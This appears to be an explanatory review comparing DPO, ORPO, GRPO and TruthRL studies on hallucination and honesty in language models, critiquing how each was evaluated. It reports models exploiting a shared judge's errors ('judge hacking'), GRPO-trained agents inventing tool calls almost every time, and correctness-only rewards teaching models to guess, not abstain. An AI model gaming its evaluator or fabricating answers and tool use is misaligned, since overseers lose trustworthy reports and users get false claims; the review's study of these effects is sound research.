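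It is unclear why the same judge gave Qwen3-8B, before training, a hallucination rate of 42.4% on the held-out prompts but 1.7% on AlpacaEval. The held-out prompts may be much harder, or the model's answers to them may have had some other fault, such as stopping before the end. If training fixed such a fault, the score would improve even if the answers were no more factual. Sorting the low-scoring answers by type of error would have settled this, but Chaduvula and colleagues did not do so.

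On AlpacaEval, Qwen3-8B's hallucination rate rose from 1.7% to 3.0% after F-DPO, or from about 14 answers to 24. Its helpfulness score was also lower than with ordinary DPO. Across the seven models, the average hallucination rate fell only slightly, from 3.5% before training to 3.1% after F-DPO. Most of the models had little room to improve on AlpacaEval, so these results don't prove that F-DPO fails on new prompts. But they only weakly support the researchers' claim that the improvement generalises, even though the same judge labelled the training pairs and scored the test.

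### How far a shared judge can mislead

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) points out that using judge models in both training and evaluation blurs the boundary between the two. The model can learn the judge's errors on the training prompts and exploit them on the test prompts, even when the test prompts are held out.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that models trained against a small judge that did not reason before scoring got higher and higher scores from that judge, while their scores from a much larger judge, gpt-oss-120b, fell very low. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) also found that training against a fixed judge with no reference answers led to no improvement when measured by a gold standard.

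F-DPO is less exposed to this problem. GPT-4o-mini labelled a fixed set of answers, mostly written by other models, so the models in training could not keep generating new answers until it wrongly approved one. They could still learn whatever distinguished the answers it approved from those it flagged. *Preference Leakage* found that a judge's bias towards models trained on its own data is hard to detect, especially on subjective questions. F-DPO's judge supplied labels, not answers, so the bias could be smaller, but nobody has measured it.

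### The human ratings and TruthfulQA

Chaduvula and colleagues offer two replies to these doubts. First, they compared GPT-4o-mini's scores with human annotations on a sample of outputs and found a correlation of 0.8. They do not give the size of the sample, say which models' answers it contained, or explain how the annotators checked facts.

A high correlation with human ratings also doesn't rule out a bias towards one model. Suppose people rate DPO and F-DPO answers equally on average, human and judge scores both have a standard deviation of 2 points, and their correlation is 0.83. If half the sample comes from each model and the judge adds one undeserved point to every F-DPO answer, the correlation falls only to about 0.80, but F-DPO appears to be one point better. Qwen2.5-14B's measured gain from F-DPO over ordinary DPO was 0.94 points.

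Measured agreement also depends on the sample. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026) warns that weak systems can inflate ranking correlations, because it is easy to agree that a very bad system is worse than a good one. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a judge matched human labels 80% of the time on the 15 software repositories used to tune it, but only 51.9% of the time on all 54. Chaduvula and colleagues do not describe any such tuning, so the comparison is loose, but it shows why agreement on a small sample needs to be confirmed on answers from the models being tested.

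TruthfulQA provides better evidence, because its multiple-choice version is scored without GPT-4o-mini. On MC1, which tests whether the model gives the correct option a higher probability than any false one, Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.500 before training, 0.472 after ordinary DPO and 0.585 after F-DPO. On MC2, which measures how much of the probability goes to true options, F-DPO raised the score from 0.357 to 0.531.

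A third measure, MC3, is identical to MC1 in all seven rows of the results, so one column is probably a copy of the other. The two should differ, because MC3 is usually the average share of a question's true options that the model ranks above every false one, and many questions have several true options. The MC1 values also don't fit the 500 questions that the researchers describe. A share of 500 questions has to be a multiple of 0.002, which 0.585 is not. The MC1 column may contain MC3 values, or the researchers may have used a different number of questions.

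Even if the scores are right, they show only that one model, which had the lowest hallucination rate in the main test, became better at ranking fixed options. Simple rules about wording can often pick the right option, so a model could score higher by learning to favour cautious wording, without learning any facts. When Qwen2.5-14B wrote its own answers, their word overlap with the reference answers (ROUGE-L) fell slightly, from 0.315 to 0.306. Chaduvula and colleagues attribute this to shorter, more careful answers, which is plausible, but they did not report whether the answers were true.

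### How much of the gain is likely to be real

The finding about ordinary DPO is the most secure. The models trained with it did not see corrected labels, so a learned preference for GPT-4o-mini's standards can't explain why they failed to improve on average. On AlpacaEval, the hallucination rate was also higher in six of seven models. The result applies to this mixture of training pairs, though, and the balancing may have made DPO perform worse than usual.

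The models' gains from F-DPO also carried over to new prompts from the same source. Part of the gain is probably better factual accuracy, because FactTune's similar gains held up when people checked the answers against Wikipedia. But the size of the improvement in accuracy is unknown, and a fivefold reduction in low scores from GPT-4o-mini is not evidence of a fivefold reduction in false claims. The experiments provide even less evidence about honesty, because they did not measure the models' beliefs, calibration or willingness to abstain.

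### A test that could settle it

Repeating the training with two judges, A and B, from unrelated model families would directly measure the effect of the shared judge. Each judge would label the same pairs, and each would then score both of the resulting models. Suppose the model trained on A's labels improves by 20 points according to A but only 8 according to B, and the reverse holds for the model trained on B's labels. Then about 12 of the 20 points reflect the preferences of a particular judge. The remaining 8 might be real, or they might come from errors that both judges share. Agreement between the judges can't settle which, because, as *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) explains, models may agree because they reason well independently or because their training had common sources.

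The test therefore also needs answers that no judge supplied. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) provides a good design for short questions. Its researchers trained a model with DPO on pairs labelled by a judge without reference answers, while keeping a reference answer to every question hidden from both the judge and the training. They tracked the gap

$$\text{gap}=P(\text{judge accepts})-P(\text{answer matches the reference}).$$

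If F-DPO raised the judge's acceptance rate from 78% to 90% while accuracy rose from 70% to 72%, the gap between them would grow from 8 points to 18, and 10 of the 12 points of apparent improvement would be false.

Evaluators would need to check each claim in a long answer against retrieved documents. *DoGMaTiQ* found that combining documents with a judge from a different model family let its evaluation withstand a test for circularity. Evaluators should report the number of supported and unsupported claims per answer, as Tian and colleagues did. They should also use harmless questions from outside the Skywork collection, so that refusals don't count as factual answers.

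Finally, people with access to sources should label answers from the starting model, the ordinary DPO model, DPO on swapped pairs and full F-DPO, without knowing which model wrote which. About 200 answers from each would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 20% to 10%. These labels can be used to calculate how often GPT-4o-mini passes a wrong answer from each model. If it passes a larger share of F-DPO's wrong answers than of the starting model's, training has made the errors harder for it to catch. The labellers should record "I don't know" separately from right and wrong answers, because the strict labelling prompt may have trained the models not to say it.

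## DPO, ORPO and GRPO compared on the same models

FactTune and F-DPO changed the labels and kept DPO. To find out whether the algorithm itself affects honesty, researchers need to train copies of one model on the same data with different methods. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2025) did roughly this with PPO, DPO, ORPO and KTO. KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization) is a relative of DPO that learns from single answers labelled good or bad instead of from pairs. The study appeared in the proceedings of a student research workshop in March 2026.

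### Five scores for one model

Janiak and colleagues applied each method to the same fine-tuned copy of LLaMA-7B, a model from 2023. The training data combined about 9,700 everyday instructions with about 10,800 safety prompts. They scored the trained models on factuality, safety, conciseness, diversity (how much the answers to one prompt vary) and proactivity (whether a refusal comes with useful guidance).

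Llama-3.1-70B judged most of these qualities by comparing each answer with a reference answer. A factuality score of 0.765 therefore means it rated 76.5% of answers at least as factual as the reference, not that 76.5% of answers were true.

The table shows scores at temperature 1, where a model samples tokens according to its unadjusted probabilities. Familiar prompts came from the same sources as the training data. BeaverTails is a set of 700 harmful prompts from another source.

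| Method | Factuality, familiar | Factuality, AlpacaEval | Conciseness, AlpacaEval | Safety, familiar | Safety, BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.740 | 0.605 | 0.487 | 0.860 | 0.602 |
| DPO | 0.765 | 0.662 | 0.256 | 0.966 | 0.917 |
| ORPO | 0.776 | 0.621 | 0.441 | 0.934 | 0.712 |
| KTO | 0.797 | 0.669 | 0.319 | 0.980 | 0.803 |
| PPO | 0.776 | 0.589 | 0.561 | 0.959 | 0.862 |

ORPO scored slightly higher than DPO on familiar prompts but lower on AlpacaEval. Its safety score dropped much more, from 0.934 to 0.712, because it complied with 42% of the harmful BeaverTails requests, compared with 11% for DPO. Janiak and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuning term in ORPO's loss may explain why its safety training generalized so poorly. This is plausible, but the safety scores measure harmlessness rather than honesty.

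The factuality result is weaker than it looks. DPO led on AlpacaEval by about 33 answers out of 805, and at temperature 0.1, where a model nearly always picks its most probable tokens, ORPO was slightly ahead (0.642 against 0.634). However, DPO led at both temperatures on a third set of prompts, which asked for several steps in sequence.

A bigger problem is that Janiak and colleagues define factuality as the accuracy *and completeness* of a response, and completeness is partly helpfulness. Longer answers tend to be more complete, so the judge may have given them higher scores for their length. The AlpacaEval scores fit that explanation well, since the ranking by factuality is almost exactly the reverse of the ranking by conciseness, with only DPO and KTO swapping places.

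One of the worked examples in the prompt could also have misled the judge. In it, a user asks whether "dish" is related to "grass", and the answer marked as more factual says that a Proto-Slavic word "dish" meant grass. The example looks like a translation from Polish, in which the words for dish (*potrawa*) and grass (*trawa*) are related, but in English the answer is a confident fabrication.

To check the judge, annotators rated 1,920 question-and-answer pairs by the same criteria. Janiak and colleagues describe agreement on safety (98.4%) and proactivity (84.8%) as particularly high, so agreement on factuality was presumably lower. If people and the judge disagreed on 15% or more of the factuality verdicts, a slight bias in the judge towards long answers could produce a gap of four points. Even good agreement would not show that the gap reflects accuracy rather than completeness, since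 the annotators would also have counted an incomplete answer as less factual.

The summarisation test comes closest to measuring hallucination. A small classifier, trained to detect claims that a source does not support, checked summaries of 1,311 Reddit posts. DPO scored 0.812 and ORPO 0.809. At temperature 0.1 they scored 0.828 and 0.829, almost the same as the model with fine-tuning alone, which scored 0.830.

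### When ORPO wrecks a model

Sinha, Garg and colleagues reported a much larger difference in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (June 2026). They trained three small models with six methods on versions of UltraFeedback, then had GPT-5.4-mini score the models' answers on MT-Bench, a test of general answer quality scored from 1 to 10.

| Model | Before | DPO | GRPO | ORPO |
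|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6.33 | 6.45 | 6.36 | 2.12 |
| Qwen3-4B | 7.35 | 7.39 | 7.35 | 5.41 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 4.84 | 4.70 | 4.69 | 4.70 |

DPO and GRPO barely changed the scores. ORPO sharply lowered Llama's score, also lowered Qwen's, and left SmolLM's about where DPO did. Llama's score fell in every category, including mathematics (from 8.25 to 2.75) and role-play (from 6.40 to 1.65). Drops this large look more like the result of broken output than of a change in style.

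To look for a cause inside the models, Sinha and colleagues trained probes to tell from a model's activations which of two answers people or judges had preferred. On Llama, the probe's accuracy fell from 84.4% in the original model to 80.3% after DPO and 78.6% after ORPO. They also found that ORPO weakened internal features the original model had used, while DPO tended to rotate them.

These measurements do not explain the collapse. On Qwen, the probe's accuracy fell from 89.0% to 84.7% after DPO and to 85.4% after ORPO, yet only the ORPO model gave worse answers. KTO made the probes far more accurate but hardly changed MT-Bench scores. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is diagnostic and does not show which internal changes caused which effects.

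The training set-up is a more likely cause of the harm than ORPO itself. ORPO ran at a learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$, ten times that of DPO, with the same effective batch size and one pass through the data. The learning rate may not be the only cause, because PPO ran at $3\times10^{-6}$ without harm, and all the methods trained only a small set of added parameters, for which such rates are not unusual.

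ORPO's results may also depend on the models' starting point. Hong and colleagues designed ORPO to replace the separate fine-tuning stage, but these models had already been through instruction training. ORPO's fine-tuning term then trained them to imitate UltraFeedback's chosen answers, many of which came from weaker models of 2023. DPO only compares those answers with rejected ones. Imitating them could explain Qwen's decline, but is unlikely to explain Llama's fall to 2.12. The comparison didn't include an ordinary fine-tuning run on the chosen answers or a second learning rate, either of which would have tested this.

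ORPO's formula gives no particular reason to expect such damage. Hong and colleagues chose the odds ratio over a plain ratio of probabilities because it penalizes the rejected answer less. Suppose the chosen answer has a length-averaged probability of 0.75 and training aims for a ratio of 9. The rejected answer's probability then has to fall to 0.25 with the odds ratio, compared with 0.083 with the plain ratio.

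### ORPO with careful tuning

In *SimPO* (2024), ORPO did not collapse, even on models that had already been instruction-tuned. The paper tuned each method's learning rate and main settings separately, having found that the best learning rate varies between methods and greatly affects results. The table gives the scores on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, as percentages.

| Starting model | Before | DPO | ORPO |
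|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 40.4 | 53.1 | 47.9 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 66.8 | 66.7 | 66.3 |
| Llama-3-Base | 45.3 | 53.5 | 56.1 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 51.7 | 59.0 | 54.4 |

DPO was ahead on three models and ORPO on one, but ORPO did less damage to other skills. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Llama-3-Instruct's score fell from 68.7% to 49.8% with DPO but only to 64.6% with ORPO. On both base models, ORPO improved the maths score while DPO lowered it. The researchers attribute this to ORPO's fine-tuning term, which Janiak and colleagues blamed for ORPO's poor safety on new prompts. Both could be right, since a term that keeps a model close to good examples may protect old skills and also limit how far new behaviour spreads.

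These are the best-controlled figures for ORPO on anything related to truthfulness, but they come from TruthfulQA, where simple rules about wording can often pick the right answer. The training prompts came from UltraFeedback, which includes TruthfulQA questions, so unless the researchers removed them, some of the gains could come from training on the test questions. The search may also have favoured DPO, because it tried learning rates only up to $10^{-6}$, an eighth of the rate Janiak and colleagues used for ORPO.

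Two other comparisons show how much ORPO's results depend on the experiment. *PORT* (2024) tuned each method extensively on the same pairs of correct and corrupted maths solutions, and ORPO reached 55.4% on GSM8K against 58.9% for DPO. In *Aligning to What?* (2025), ORPO hardly changed Llama 3. One reward model scored the model's answers at an average of 0.062 both before and after ORPO, and 0.071 after DPO.

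The most direct test of ORPO on hallucination uses code. *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026) trained models to fill a gap in a program, using pairs whose rejected completions were plausible errors written by leading models. This time DPO collapsed, apparently because it taught the model to keep writing past the end of the gap. ORPO came within one point of ordinary fine-tuning on exact matches, so the rejected completions added almost nothing, and most of the benefit came from training on well-chosen correct ones.

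The evidence on ORPO and honesty is thin, consisting of a judge's score that mixes accuracy with completeness, a multiple-choice test and a study of code. None of these measured whether ORPO makes a model admit ignorance, state its confidence accurately or stop contradicting what it represents as true. When Yuan and colleagues used CPO, a similar method, to train Llama-3 on biographies, the model became much worse at spotting false premises, which is a reason not to assume that ORPO would be safe.

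### Following a text against memory

Few studies directly compare GRPO with DPO on hallucination. The most detailed is Gupta and Gupta's *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (September 2026), which tests whether a model follows a text that contradicts what it has learned. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with five versions of GRPO, three of supervised fine-tuning, and DPO.

They found 1,089 facts that the model could state without help, then put a false version of each in the prompt and recorded whether the model repeated the false version or answered from memory. The update rate is the share of answers that repeated the false version, out of those that did either. It was 55.8% before training.

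The five versions of GRPO raised this rate by 0.4 to 3.6 percentage points. When Gupta and Gupta repeated two of them with four random seeds, the average gains shrank to 0.6 and 1.7 points, neither clearly different from zero. Fine-tuning on examples where text and memory conflict added 6.2 points, and DPO added 8.7.

On ConFiQA, the dataset that supplied DPO's training pairs, DPO did far better. Across five models from three families, it raised the update rate from 36–59% to 94–98%. The update rate excludes answers that followed neither source. When a judge model labelled a sample of the outputs, the share of all ConFiQA answers that followed the text rose from 46% to 70%.

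A high score here means less hallucination only in the sense that the model stays faithful to a document. If a prompt states that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, a model that answers "Rome" passes, although the answer is false and the model can say "Paris" when asked without the text. Users want this faithfulness when they ask for a summary or have a question about a contract. But the ConFiQA prompt gives a passage and asks a question without saying "according to the text", so answering "Rome" could also count as saying something the model does not represent as true. Training a model to trust its prompt more may help with documents but hurt when a user is mistaken.

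### What changed inside the models

Gupta and Gupta also tested whether training had created something new in the model. Before training, they computed the difference between the model's average activations on questions where it followed the text and on questions where it followed its memory. They called this difference a "grounding direction", and could add it to or subtract it from the activations while the model was answering.

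Adding the direction to the untrained model made it follow the text 10.9 points more often than adding a random direction of the same size did. Subtracting the direction lowered that rate by 27.6 points in the DPO model and by 40.5 points in the model fine-tuned on conflicts, again compared with a random direction. At the highest strength that had no serious side effects, adding the direction produced 35% of DPO's gain without any training.

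They found further evidence in the attention heads, which move information between tokens. They switched off each of the model's 336 heads in turn to see which mattered most for this task. In every trained version they checked, at least seven of the eight most important heads were the same as before training. The eight heads that mattered most for recalling facts from memory were entirely different.

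DPO therefore seems to have strengthened a mechanism the model already had. The model reached about 90% of its final ConFiQA score after a fifth of the training. DeepSeekMath similarly concluded that GRPO increased the frequency of correct answers the model could already produce. The DPO result suggests that preference training works best when the model is already capable of the desired behaviour. The researchers tracked only one direction and one set of heads, so DPO may also have created new mechanisms elsewhere in the network.

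### Why this does not show that DPO beats GRPO

GRPO learned what it was rewarded for. In one version, the reward was the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct answer to an ordinary question about a set of documents, and that overlap rose from 0.442 to 0.563. But four of the five versions did not reward the model for following a text that contradicted its memory. DPO trained directly on this behavior, using 4,500 pairs in which the chosen answer followed the text and the rejected one followed memory.

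The fifth version rewarded the answer given in a conflicting text, which is close to what DPO's labels did, but gained only 0.8 points. That result deserves more weight, but it comes from a single run. GRPO also had little to learn from, because all eight sampled answers earned the same reward on 61% of training questions, so the advantages were zero. Gupta and Gupta tried to fix this by briefly fine-tuning on 200 examples, which made the text's answer appear more often among the samples. But the share of questions with no signal stayed at about 62%, and GRPO then added only 0.1 points.

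Gupta and Gupta limit their claim to the recipes they tested, and they point to other work in which GRPO had an explicit reward for using evidence. Their automatic scoring is crude, since it searches the output for the candidate answers. On 100 outputs, most chosen because the automatic score and the judge disagreed, the automatic score matched one researcher's labels 53% of the time and the judge matched them 78% of the time.

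### Reasoning training and invented tools

In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) used GRPO and DPO one after the other on the same model. They studied what happens when agents, which are models that can call tools such as a calculator or a weather service, don't have the tool they need.

Their test has 296 requests in each of two settings. In the first, the model has no tools, and the user asks it to use one by name. In the second, it has one irrelevant tool, such as a calculator when the user wants the weather. The model can't complete any of the requests, so the only honest reply is to say so. A judge model flagged answers that invented a tool or misused the irrelevant one.

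Yin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO to reason and then call tools. They also trained a version that called tools without reasoning first. They tried to repair the reasoning model with an instruction in the prompt and with DPO. The table's last column gives the score on ordinary tool tasks that can be completed.

| Model | Hallucination, no tool | Hallucination, irrelevant tool | Task reward |
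|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| GRPO, no reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| GRPO, with reasoning | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |
| The same, with a warning in the prompt | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| The same, after DPO | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

GRPO with reasoning doubled the reward and made the model invent tool use almost every time. Practice with tools cannot be the only cause, because hallucination also rose when the researchers used GRPO to train the model on school maths problems. The model's ability to follow instructions fell only slightly.

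Yin and colleagues conclude that the reasoning step, more than reinforcement learning in general, drives the increase. The two versions of GRPO used the same data and reward function, which makes them a good comparison. But the reasoning version's reward rose much more, by 0.23 compared with 0.06, and part of the extra hallucination may come from a stronger tendency to call tools. In the irrelevant-tool setting, but not the no-tool setting, the prompt for reasoning models also told them to think and then call functions, which could have inflated the 100%.

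*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) is evidence that the reward also matters, and that reasoning training does not have to increase hallucination if the reward checks each step. It trained Qwen2.5-7B to reason with a reward for the factual accuracy of each step, and the model's score on HaluEval-QA, a hallucination test, rose from 48% to 83%. The model was more factual than one trained with ordinary GRPO, although their answers were about equally long.

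The DPO pairs in *The Reasoning Trap* covered two cases. If the tool was missing, the chosen answer said so and the rejected one invented a tool and its output. If the tool was available, the chosen answer used it and the rejected one refused. The second kind of pair was meant to keep the model from learning to refuse everything.

DPO cut hallucination by 34 points without a tool and 29 points with an irrelevant one. The reward fell from 0.45 to 0.34, losing almost half of what GRPO had gained. After DPO, the model still hallucinated more than the original. If hallucination and reward had moved back towards their starting values in proportion, a reward of 0.34 would have corresponded to a hallucination rate of about 64% in the no-tool setting. The actual rate was 56%, so DPO did a little better than undoing half of the GRPO training.

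Yin and colleagues say that reducing hallucination "unavoidably" reduces performance, which is too strong a conclusion from one DPO run. They did not report results for other DPO settings or for a different balance between the two kinds of pair. They also did not include the missing-tool cases in GRPO's reward, which would have tested whether the model could learn both skills together. Their result shows that labels for honest abstention can reduce hallucination caused by a success-only reward, but not that DPO itself makes models more honest than GRPO does, because the two methods were used with different objectives.

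### What a fair comparison has to hold fixed

Most of these experiments changed more than the algorithm. A fair comparison needs the same starting model and prompts, labels or rewards from the same source, and equal effort in tuning each method. Using the same settings throughout does not ensure equal tuning. *Evaluating GRPO and DPO for Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) applied uniform settings to four sizes of Qwen2.5, and its researchers admit that these may not suit every size.

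That study tested whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer, which is one kind of honesty. Gupta and Gupta report that GRPO beat DPO on this test at 14 billion parameters, whereas they ranked DPO above GRPO for a different behaviour. But DPO was trained on a separate set of about 1,200 preference examples, so the data could explain the difference.

| Study | Same starting model | Same data and label source | Separate tuning for each method | What it tested |
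|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janiak and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Reported only for PPO | Accuracy and completeness, by a judge |
| Sinha and colleagues | Yes | Versions of one dataset | None reported | General answer quality |
| *SimPO* | Yes | Yes | Yes | TruthfulQA, multiple choice |
| *PORT* | Yes | Yes | Yes | Accuracy in maths |
| Gupta and Gupta | Yes | No | None reported | Following a supplied text |
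| *Evaluating GRPO and DPO for Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* | Yes | No | Uniform settings | Faithful reasoning |

Only *SimPO* and *PORT* meet all these conditions. Both compare DPO with ORPO, but neither includes GRPO or tests whether a model admits what it does not know.

Using the same label source for DPO and GRPO is difficult. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) compared them on Qwen3-8B. DPO reduced hallucination by 8.5 points in long answers and 3.4 in short ones, less than reinforcement learning with an all-or-nothing check against retrieved documents. However, DPO's pairs came from VeriScore. The researchers did not build pairs from the all-or-nothing check because many prompts produced only passes or only failures, and a pair needs one of each.

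A fair test is still possible on short questions with known answers. Researchers could sample eight answers per question from one model and have a single checker mark each as right, wrong or "I don't know". Each mark would have a fixed score. They would train one copy of the model with GRPO, using the scores as rewards, and two more with DPO and ORPO, using pairs ranked by the same scores. A fourth copy, fine-tuned only on the chosen answers, would show whether the rejected answers help. DPO and ORPO would also need versions that refresh their pairs during training. Otherwise, GRPO might win because of fresher data rather than its loss.

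## TruthRL: a GRPO reward that separates wrong answers from "I don't know"

A checker that marks each short answer as right, wrong or "I don't know" can also supply the rewards for GRPO. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025; published at ICML 2026) gave a correct answer +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. On a benchmark of factual questions with web pages supplied, this training cut Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's hallucination rate (the share of all questions it answered wrongly) from 43.5% to 19.4% and raised its accuracy from 48.8% to 56.6%.

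### Why a reward for correctness removes abstention

If a model gets +1 for a correct answer and −1 for everything else, including "I don't know", even a wild guess is better than abstaining, just as it is on a test that gives no credit for abstaining.

Under GRPO, this can discourage abstention but never encourage it. If a group contains at least one correct answer, every abstention in it gets a negative advantage. If it contains none, the group provides no training signal. A model that is right only 5% of the time will still have a correct answer in about a third of its groups of eight responses, so training discourages abstention even on questions that the model nearly always gets wrong.

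Separate evidence comes from mathematics. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four small models on about 40,000 competition problems, using PPO and a reward of 1 for a correct solution and 0 for anything else. Each problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. They then tested the models on unsolvable problems, such as ones missing a necessary number. On one set of these, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 30% before training and 8% afterwards. The other three models ended at 1% or less, though most of the models had seldom declined before training.

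Shi and colleagues next replaced 10% of the training problems with unsolvable variants, on which only "I don't know" earned the reward. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then declined 85% of the unsolvable problems in the same set, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct declined 79%. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, declined only 4% and needed a larger share of unsolvable problems in training. The loss of accuracy was modest. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 90% to 85% on school maths and stayed at 72% on a harder set.

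The same model also declined 99% of unanswerable questions outside mathematics, such as where all aliens are located. Shi and colleagues take this as a sign that it had learned to recognise the limits of its knowledge. But all their answerable test questions were mathematical, so a model that had learned to decline every factual question would have scored just as well. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the unsolvable variants in the training data, and two of the researchers found that about 13% of a sample were not valid. Training on those could have rewarded the model for declining problems it could solve.

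TruthRL tries to teach a model to abstain on questions that it can't answer but someone else could, without anyone labelling those questions in advance.

### One group under both rewards

Suppose a model writes four answers to a question: one correct, two wrong and one "I don't know". With two-valued rewards, the mean reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87. With three-valued rewards, the mean is −0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.83.

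| Answer | Two-valued reward | Advantage | Three-valued reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1 | +1.73 | +1 | +1.51 |
| Wrong (each) | −1 | −0.58 | −1 | −0.90 |
| "I don't know" | −1 | −0.58 | 0 | +0.30 |

The three-valued reward pushes the abstention up, though much less than the correct answer.

The general rule is simple. If a group of $G$ answers has $n_c$ correct and $n_w$ wrong, abstentions add nothing to the total, so the average reward is

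$$\bar R=\frac{n_c-n_w}{G}.$$

An abstention earns 0, which is above this average exactly when $n_w>n_c$. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) derives the same threshold from expected rewards, showing that abstaining is better when fewer than half of the model's attempts are right. The reward is Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule with $t=0.5$, used for training instead of testing.

The biggest difference is on questions the model never gets right. With three wrong answers and one abstention, the abstention has an advantage of +1.73, whereas the two-valued reward gives no signal. With three correct answers and one abstention, the abstention gets −1.73, which discourages the model from declining questions it can answer. GRPO can reinforce abstention only if the model sometimes abstains, so the prompt tells it to answer "I don't know" when uncertain. These advantages show what the reward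 favours but don't predict the outcome of training. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that under some conditions such rewards can drive a model towards refusing everything.

### Results with documents

Wei and colleagues trained their models on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions with up to 50 web pages for each question. The training set had only 656 questions, according to Pan and colleagues. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's results, in percentages, on CRAG's test questions with documents. R-Tuning, an earlier method, fine-tunes a model to say "I don't know" to questions on which all 256 sampled answers were wrong.

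| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong, of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8 | 43.5 | 7.7 | 47.1 |
| Fine-tuning on reference answers | 50.7 | 49.3 | 0.0 | 49.3 |
| R-Tuning | 48.4 | 33.1 | 18.5 | 40.6 |
| GRPO, two-valued reward | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 | 39.6 |
| GRPO, three-valued reward | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 | 25.5 |

The two-valued reward produced the most correct answers and almost eliminated abstention, as expected from the arithmetic. Switching to the three-valued reward lowered accuracy by 3.7 points and the error rate by 20.1 points. The two-valued reward is preferable only to someone who values a correct answer more than five times as much as they mind a wrong one.

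The model also hallucinated less on three question sets it was not trained on. On HotpotQA, where each question requires facts from more than one document, its hallucination rate fell from 49.0% to 14.9%.

The abstract of the paper's 2025 version gives a 28.9% reduction in hallucination, and the conclusion of the 2026 version gives 40.1%. Both are differences in percentage points for Llama with documents, averaged over four benchmarks, and TruthRL's own average hallucination rate is 18.8% in both. The smaller figure compares TruthRL with the two-valued reward, and the larger compares it with ordinary fine-tuning, which hallucinated most.

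### Results from memory alone

Without documents, hallucination fell by as much, but the models answered fewer questions. Averaged over the four benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's hallucination rate dropped from 61.4% to 12.9%, while its abstention rate rose from about 16% to 68%. Its accuracy fell from 22.7% to 18.6%, a loss of almost a fifth of its correct answers. On MuSiQue, the hardest benchmark, accuracy more than halved, from 7.9% to 3.6%.

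Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost less accuracy, dropping from 32.1% to 31.0%, while its hallucination rate fell from 53.1% to 20.5%. These results support the claim that the training reduces guessing, but not that it adds knowledge.

### New facts, better reading or more abstention

In the most favourable case, Llama on CRAG with documents, wrong answers fell by 24.1 points. Correct answers rose by 7.8 points and abstentions by 16.3, so about a third of the reduction is matched by extra correct answers. The table gives accuracy and hallucination on CRAG with documents for all six models that Wei and colleagues trained.

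| Model | Correct, before | Correct, after | Wrong, before | Wrong, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.1 | 38.1 | 45.4 | 16.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 47.0 | 48.9 | 45.1 | 21.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.0 | 50.4 | 38.4 | 17.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.8 | 56.6 | 43.5 | 19.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 56.2 | 58.2 | 27.1 | 18.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58.5 | 57.9 | 26.4 | 17.3 |

In the other five, accuracy changed by two points or less, or fell. Most of the reduction in errors across these models is abstention.

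Llama-3.1-8B's extra accuracy probably came from reading the documents better. On Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google, documents raised its accuracy from 43.9% to 44.9% before training and from 43.8% to 53.7% after training. Its accuracy without documents barely changed, so new facts can't explain the improvement. Qwen2.5-7B already gained 22 points from documents on the same questions before training, which left it less room to improve.

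The results for the two-valued reward support the same conclusion. With documents, it raised Llama's accuracy on CRAG by 11.5 points, and the untrained model had abstained on only 7.7% of the questions. Even if every abstention had become a correct answer, at least 3.8 points of the gain would still have to come from questions the model used to get wrong. Some of that improvement could come from better formatting, since an untrained model sometimes fails to give its answer in the required form.

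### What a later re-run found

Accuracy can stay the same when improvements and losses cancel out. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the two separately in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*. They retrained three models with TruthRL's reward on three sets of factual questions, without documents, and compared each model with its original version.

The starting model answered every question, and a program then withheld its lowest-confidence answers until both models answered the same share of questions.

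If $r_0$ is the starting model's error rate and $c$ is the share of questions answered, the error rate among those answers is

$$r(c)=\frac{r_0}{c}-G_{\text{ans}}-\frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{\text{dis}}.$$

$G_{\text{ans}}$ measures how much the model's answers improved. It is the number of wrong answers that became right minus the number of right answers that became wrong, all divided by the number of questions answered. $G_{\text{dis}}$ measures how well the model chooses when to abstain. It is the share of abstentions that were on questions the starting model got wrong.

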